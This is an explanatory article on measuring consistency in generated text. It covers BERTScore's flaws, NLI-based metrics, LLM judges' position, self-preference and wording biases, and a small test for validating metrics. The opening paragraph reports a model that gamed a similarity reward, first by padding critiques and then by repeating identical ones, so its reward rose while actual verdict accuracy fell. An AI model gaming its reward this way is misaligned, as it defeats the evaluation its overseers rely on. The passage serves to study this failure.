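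*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear case of a model gaming a similarity metric. The model learned to write critiques of answers and was rewarded for similarity to human critiques. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote too many critiques, to cover everything a person might have mentioned. Its reward rose, but its benchmark performance fell. The researchers switched to F1, which should discourage this, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. The similarity reward rose again while a separate reward for reaching the right verdict declined.

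A language model computed the similarity in that experiment, but BERTScore has the same two weaknesses, because recall doesn't penalize added text and greedy matching can match several tokens to the same one. Suppose a candidate has two sentences of equal length, with average match scores of 0.95 and 0.80. Its precision is 0.875. If the candidate repeats the higher-scoring sentence three more times and the token vectors stay about the same, precision rises to (4 × 0.95 + 0.80) / 5, or 0.92, while recall doesn't change. F1 therefore rises, although the text has only become more repetitive.

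## Methods that test consistency directly, and their own errors

Several methods find contradictions more reliably than similarity scores do, because they test for entailment or contradiction instead of how similar two texts are. These methods also make errors, and BERTScore is still better than some of them at rating ordinary translations.

### Which text has to follow from which

A classifier for natural language inference takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (*e*), contradicts it (*c*), or does neither (*n*). The three probabilities add up to 1. BERTScore's encoder processes each text separately, but these classifiers usually process both together, so a *not* in one can directly affect how the network represents the matching verb in the other.

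An *NLI metric* turns the probabilities into a score. For example, EntScore, introduced with EDUCAT, uses a story's opening as the premise and its ending as the hypothesis. When a metric compares generated text with a reference, either text can be the premise, and the choice changes what the metric tests. Suppose the reference is *Mara walked home in the rain*.

| Candidate | Reference as premise | Candidate as premise |
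|---|---|---|
| *It was raining as Mara went home on foot* | Entailment | Entailment |
| *Mara went home* | Entailment | Neutral |
| *Mara walked home in the rain with her brother* | Neutral | Entailment |
| *Mara took the tram home* | Contradiction | Contradiction |

When the reference is the premise, the metric checks for claims in the candidate that the reference doesn't support, but not for omissions. Swapping the two checks for omissions but not additions. A translation should be equivalent to its reference, and checking that requires testing in both directions. A summary only has to follow from its source, so the source is the premise.

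A score of −*c* suits a story better than a score of *e*, because *e* penalises anything the premise doesn't support, including Mara's brother, while −*c* penalises only contradictions.

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tried five formulas (*e*, −*c*, *e* − *n*, *e* − *c* and *e* − *n* − 2*c*) in each direction and averaged over both. For translations, *e* averaged over both directions worked well. For summaries compared with their source article, −*c* worked best. For summaries compared with a reference, *e* − *c* with the candidate as the premise worked best, and it gives high scores mainly to summaries that cover the reference.

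### A paraphrase against a near copy

Chen and Eger's main test addresses premise 2 directly. They gave each metric a reference sentence and two candidates. One was a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the wording as much as possible, and the other was a near copy with a serious error. For the reference *Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year*, the paraphrase had *one hundred billion dollars* and the near copy had *$814 billion*. A metric scored correctly if it rated the paraphrase higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

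The study used nine kinds of content error, including negations, wrong numbers, names and pronouns, added nouns and missing words, and three kinds of fluency error, such as spelling mistakes. It also measured how well each metric's scores correlated with human ratings of ordinary translations.

| Metric | Right on content errors | Correlation with ratings of single translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.2% | 0.380 |
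| MoverScore | 46.9% | 0.567 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.0% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| NLI metric, RoBERTa | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| NLI metric, DeBERTa | 92.3% | 0.439 |

BERTScore and the first NLI metric both used RoBERTa-large, so network size can't explain the 31-point gap between them. The gap comes from the NLI metric's extra training on inference and its use of a classifier instead of cosine similarity.

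The other five metrics keep the same order on the ordinary ratings, but the two NLI metrics drop from the top to just above BLEU. Chen and Eger suggest that this happens because inference classifiers learn from artificial sentences such as *A girl is playing on a piano*, which differ from the news and other texts in translation tests. The NLI metrics also did little better than guessing on most fluency errors, which human raters notice. Another likely reason is that the classifiers' scores tend to be extreme. In Chen and Eger's printed examples, sound paraphrases score 0.78 to 0.98, and faulty copies score 0 to 0.04. If translations with one error and with five errors both score close to 0, the metric can't rank them as people would.

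The two kinds of metric can be combined. With *N* as the NLI score, *M* as the other metric's score and *w* as a weight between 0 and 1, Chen and Eger computed

C = w · N + (1 − w) · M

after rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1. With *w* at 0.2, BERTScore's correlation with the translation ratings rose by about 4% and its accuracy on all twelve kinds of error by about 24%. These are relative gains, so the correlation goes from 0.62 to roughly 0.645 and the accuracy from 65% to roughly 81%.

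One of their examples shows why such a small weight is enough. A sentence says that President George W. Bush believes in markets, and the faulty copy calls him *she*. BERTScore gave the copy 0.982 and the paraphrase 0.980, while the NLI metric gave them 0.000 and 0.951. At a weight of 0.2, the NLI scores raise the paraphrase by 0.19 relative to the copy, and BERTScore lowers it by only 0.0016. Even if rescaling made BERTScore's difference ten times as large, the paraphrase would still score much higher. When two translations are both sound, or both bad, their NLI scores are often nearly equal, so BERTScore determines the order.

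Chen and Eger initially chose their formulas using the same data they tested them on, which could have inflated the NLI metrics' scores. When they chose the formulas again without the data set used for testing, accuracy on errors planted in translations fell by only 0.7%.

Their results for summaries are the most relevant to the difference between consistency and coherence. They used Kendall's coefficient to compare average scores for the systems in SummEval with human ratings of each quality.

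| Metric | Coherence ratings | Consistency ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.618 | 0.221 |
| NLI metric, RoBERTa | 0.147 | 0.632 |
| NLI metric, DeBERTa | 0.250 | 0.706 |

The NLI metrics track consistency far better than BERTScore does, and coherence far worse. So a good test for contradictions can't simply replace a measure of coherence. (Zhao and colleagues had found only 0.30 for BERTScore and coherence on the same collection, so the settings evidently matter here as well.)

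### Why another test put BERTScore at 98%

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) reported that BERTScore detected 98.11% of the errors they had planted in translations. They used about 31,000 examples from ten languages and 35 kinds of change, many of which Chen and Eger also used. Both papers used BERTScore with RoBERTa-large.

The results differ because the studies made different comparisons. Karpinska and colleagues took a machine translation, made one change to it, and checked whether the changed version scored lower against the reference. In one example, the opening date of a Chinese consulate changes from 1979 to 1997. Apart from that change, both versions differ from the reference in the same ways, so any drop in score counts as a success for the metric. Chen and Eger instead tested whether metrics penalized an error more than a difference in wording. Hanna and Bojar's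 easy and hard comparisons had differed in the same way.

Karpinska and colleagues also measured how far the score dropped. They divided the drop by the one that results from replacing the whole translation with an empty text:

z = [S(reference, original) − S(reference, changed)] / [S(reference, original) − S(reference, empty)]

For BERTScore, *z* was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, and 0.33 for a sentence written without capital letters. BERTScore therefore penalised the harmless removal of capitals more than seven times as much as a wrong number. The two papers' findings are compatible because an error nearly always lowers BERTScore, but often by less than a harmless difference does.

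The easier comparison suits someone who wants to know whether an edit has damaged a text. Researchers comparing different systems face something closer to the harder one, because the systems word their outputs differently. But Chen and Eger chose paraphrases that were far from the reference and errors that were close to it, so their 60.9% shows how BERTScore does on difficult cases, not how often it misranks ordinary outputs.

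### Checking a long text piece by piece

NLI classifiers learn mostly from pairs of short sentences and do worse on longer texts. When Chen and Eger compared summaries with whole news articles instead of references, accuracy on content errors fell from 91% to 72% for one classifier and from 84% to 63% for the other. The classifiers did better on a set of errors made by real summarisation systems, scoring the correct summary higher 87% and 89% of the time.

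The obvious remedy is to split the text into sentences or single claims, test them in pairs and combine the results. Claims are better units than sentences because a sentence such as *Mara, who grew up in Porto, locked the door at six* contains two claims, and one may be false while the other is true. A program that extracts claims can also replace *she* with *Mara*, so that each claim makes sense on its own.

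To find contradictions within one text, the program has to check every pair of claims. A text with *k* claims has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows what happens if the classifier mislabels 1% of consistent pairs as contradictions.

| Claims | Pairs | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | Almost 100% |

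The last column assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but the expected number of false alarms doesn't depend on that assumption. For at most one in ten consistent texts with 20 claims to get a false alarm, the error rate per pair has to be about 0.06% or lower.

If the program scores a text by its worst pair, a single false alarm can give a consistent text a bad score. If it averages all the pairs instead, a real contradiction barely changes the score. For example, if one of 190 pairs has a contradiction probability of 0.95 and the others have 0.02, the average is 0.025, compared with 0.02 for a text without any contradiction. The same dilution affects BERTScore.

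Comparing sentences in pairs can also miss a contradiction. An example is *The bakery closes at six. Mara always leaves an hour after it closes. Mara left at six today.* Any two of these sentences can be true together, but all three can't. Splitting a text therefore doesn't always help. Chen and Eger tested SummaC, a published method that compares source and summary sentence by sentence. On errors they planted in summaries, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 72% for the same classifier applied to the whole texts.

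A large language model can read the whole text before it looks for conflicts. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that uses OpenAI's o4-mini on stories that can run to 10,000 words or more. The checker first picks out passages that might conflict, guided by five categories of error such as timeline and characterisation, so it doesn't have to compare every sentence with every other. It then compares these passages in pairs. For each contradiction, it explains the conflict and quotes both passages so that a reader can check them.

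Such checks are important for stories because contradictory statements can be far apart. In the stories Li and colleagues examined, contradictions about geography were on average 31% of the story's length away from the fact they contradicted. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that people, too, have trouble noticing contradictions that are far apart in unfamiliar texts. It therefore requires a model to identify the conflicting sentences as well as answer yes or no.

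To test their checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, a recall of 55%, and 88.4% of its reports were correct. These figures imply about 72 false alarms, or roughly one for every three stories. Two professional web novelists found only 17.1% of the errors. But they finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful editor would find.

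The planted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026), which tests systems that review scientific papers, used a language model to plant contradictions. People who read 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. The paper also reported that every review system did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

The share of correct reports also depends on how common errors are. Li and colleagues had planted five in each story, but in stories by GPT-5, the most consistent model they tested, the checker reported only about one error for every eleven stories. With so few errors, even occasional false alarms could make up a much larger share of the reports. The checker also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as a lie that the ending exposes.

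### Writing a rubric for consistency

Li and colleagues' checker is a specialised LLM judge. More commonly, researchers give a language model a single prompt, as in MedMeta, where three models scored medical conclusions. Gao and colleagues say such a prompt typically contains a role for the model, instructions, the criterion, the texts and the answer format. The judge can give a score, choose the better of two texts, rank several, answer yes or no, or list errors by type.

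The criterion given to an LLM judge needs as much care as the choice between *e* and −*c* in an NLI metric. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) told their judges that a consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". This rule works well for summaries but is too strict for stories, as is scoring by *e*.

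*When Stories Evolve* (2026) uses a rule designed for fiction. Before reporting a contradiction, the judge has to identify the earlier fact, the later claim that conflicts with it, the reason both can't be true, and the missing transition between them. The transition matters because facts in a story can change. A character can be in Lisbon in one scene and in Porto in the next without contradiction if she took a train in between. The judge may also answer "uncertain".

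In August 2026, that paper compared the majority verdict of three judges with human labels for 120 stories. The verdicts matched the labels 85.7% of the time. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the judges' accuracy on consistent cases and their accuracy on inconsistent cases, was 82.0%.

That is far better than any similarity score has achieved on stories, but a single verdict may still not be reliable enough. Suppose 10 out of 100 stories contain a contradiction, and a panel correctly classifies 82% of those stories and 82% of the consistent ones. It will flag about 8 of the 10 contradictory stories and about 16 of the 90 consistent ones, so two thirds of its flags will be wrong. A rubric that requires quotations makes these false alarms much quicker to reject.

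### Order effects

A judge that compares two texts should choose the same one whichever comes first, but often it doesn't. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 models in March and April 2026 for *Reliability without Validity*. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured *position bias* as the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. The table also shows how often four of the judges chose the correct answer on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in fields such as mathematics and coding, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects this agreement with the correct answers for chance.

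| Judge | Position bias | Agreement on JudgeBench | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 64.5% | 0.289 |

The best judges of early 2026 were therefore both accurate and nearly free of position bias on these tasks. Norman and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, so the results with reasoning might differ. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a comparison, with a reliability of 0.992, but repeating a judgement doesn't reveal a bias that is the same every time.

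A judge with a low position bias may still be affected by the order of the texts, because favouring the first text in some pairs and the second in others can produce a bias of zero. The share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped is more informative. Its median was 9% for conversational answers and 17% on JudgeBench.

Summaries seem to be harder. In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues reported a test of four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. The summaries were very similar, and Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges rely on position when they can't detect a clear difference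 in quality.

The same model can do well on one task and badly on another. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on conversational answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries from SummEval. Among the comparisons where its verdict depended on the order of the summaries, it chose whichever came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one.

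Running each comparison in both orders at least exposes the unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (October 2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change their verdict. On the pairs where it did, their first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. But about a third of the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were also wrong.

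Zarei and colleagues cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judges declare a tie and having them analyse each summary separately first. The median disagreement was then 15.3% for consistency and 10.3% for coherence. Disagreement fell largely because the judges declared more ties. They consistently chose a winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and nobody checked whether people would also have called the rest ties.

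### A judge's own outputs, and longer ones

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias matters when the same model writes and scores a text, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zarei and colleagues found none in GPT-OSS-120b, whose win rate when it judged its own outputs was within 1.5 points of its win rate when the other judges did.

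Two papers from April 2026 did find self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some in every model it tested, all of which handle both images and text. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. But in the study by Yim and colleagues, GPT-4o rated its own answers about wounds above the doctors' answers, so a model that shows little self-preference on one task may show more on another.

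Model judges may favour their own text because they rate predictable text more highly, and their own text is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference score was still 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge identified an output as its own. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee neutrality.

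Results on length also conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 57% after they made the lengths nearly equal. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

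### The wording of the question

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, April 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two wordings of the instructions. Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers subtracted that disagreement. If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time with the same wording but only 80% of the time with a different one, the new wording accounts for a drop of 15 percentage points.

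Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable of the four tasks. Its loss was roughly three times the next largest, and it remained the largest with a two-value scale. Checking facts and choosing between two texts were more stable.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in October with five wordings and five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. The paper measured agreement between the wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts.

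| What the judges rated | Average kappa across wordings |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows from the evidence | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply in a dialogue is understandable | 0.31 |
| Overall quality of a reply in a dialogue | 0.26 |

For comparison, human annotators who received the different wordings reached 0.80, and the models reached 0.89 when the prompt didn't change. The judges were most stable on the question closest to external consistency, perhaps because it leaves less room for interpretation. Even on that question, individual models ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5.

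Changing the judge model can affect verdicts as much as changing the wording. Subasic and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 agreed much less on summaries (kappa 0.25) than on more objective tasks (kappa 0.82). Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable, but it can't correct an error that all the wordings share. Even a stable judge therefore has to be compared with human labels for the quality being measured.

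### A small check for any metric

Anyone who wants to use a metric for consistency can test it first on a few dozen matched sets of texts, much as Chen and Eger did. Each set starts from a short reference and contains a sound paraphrase, a near copy with one claim reversed, and a copy with the sentences in the wrong order. For example:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | *Mara locked the bakery at six. The tram was full, so she walked home. Her brother had kept some soup warm for her.* |
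| Paraphrase | *Mara shut up shop at six o'clock. With no room on the tram, she went home on foot. The soup her brother had saved was still hot.* |
| Reversal | *Mara locked the bakery at six. The tram was full, so she walked home. Her brother had kept no soup warm for her.* |
| Reordered | *Her brother had kept some soup warm for her. The tram was full, so she walked home. Mara locked the bakery at six.* |

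The metric scores the paraphrase, the reversal and the reordered text against the reference. It passes the first comparison if the paraphrase scores higher than the reversal, and the second if the paraphrase scores higher than the reordered text. Ties count as fails. The two results should stay separate because a metric may be good at detecting contradictions but poor at detecting bad order, as the NLI metrics might well be.

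The texts should come from the task in question and be about equally long. A second person should confirm that the paraphrase keeps the meaning and that the faulty versions read naturally apart from the intended fault. It also helps to reword some of the reversals so that they share no more vocabulary with the reference than the paraphrases do. If a metric scores the paraphrases above these reworded reversals but below the reversals that nearly copy the reference, it is sensitive to the reversal but gives more weight to wording.

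A method that uses no reference gets the context instead. If the aim is to find self-contradictions, the reversed claim must conflict with another sentence in the same text, such as *Mara had never had a brother*. An LLM judge that compares two texts should see them in both orders and count as correct only if it chooses the sound one both times.

With 100 sets, a metric that scores at random will usually win between 40 and 60 comparisons of each kind. Winning 55 is therefore no evidence that the metric works, while winning 90 would be strong evidence that it can detect this kind of fault in this kind of text. With only 25 sets, random scoring can easily produce anything from 8 to 17 wins. Twenty-five sets are enough to reject a metric that nearly always scores the reversal higher, but too few to choose between two good metrics.
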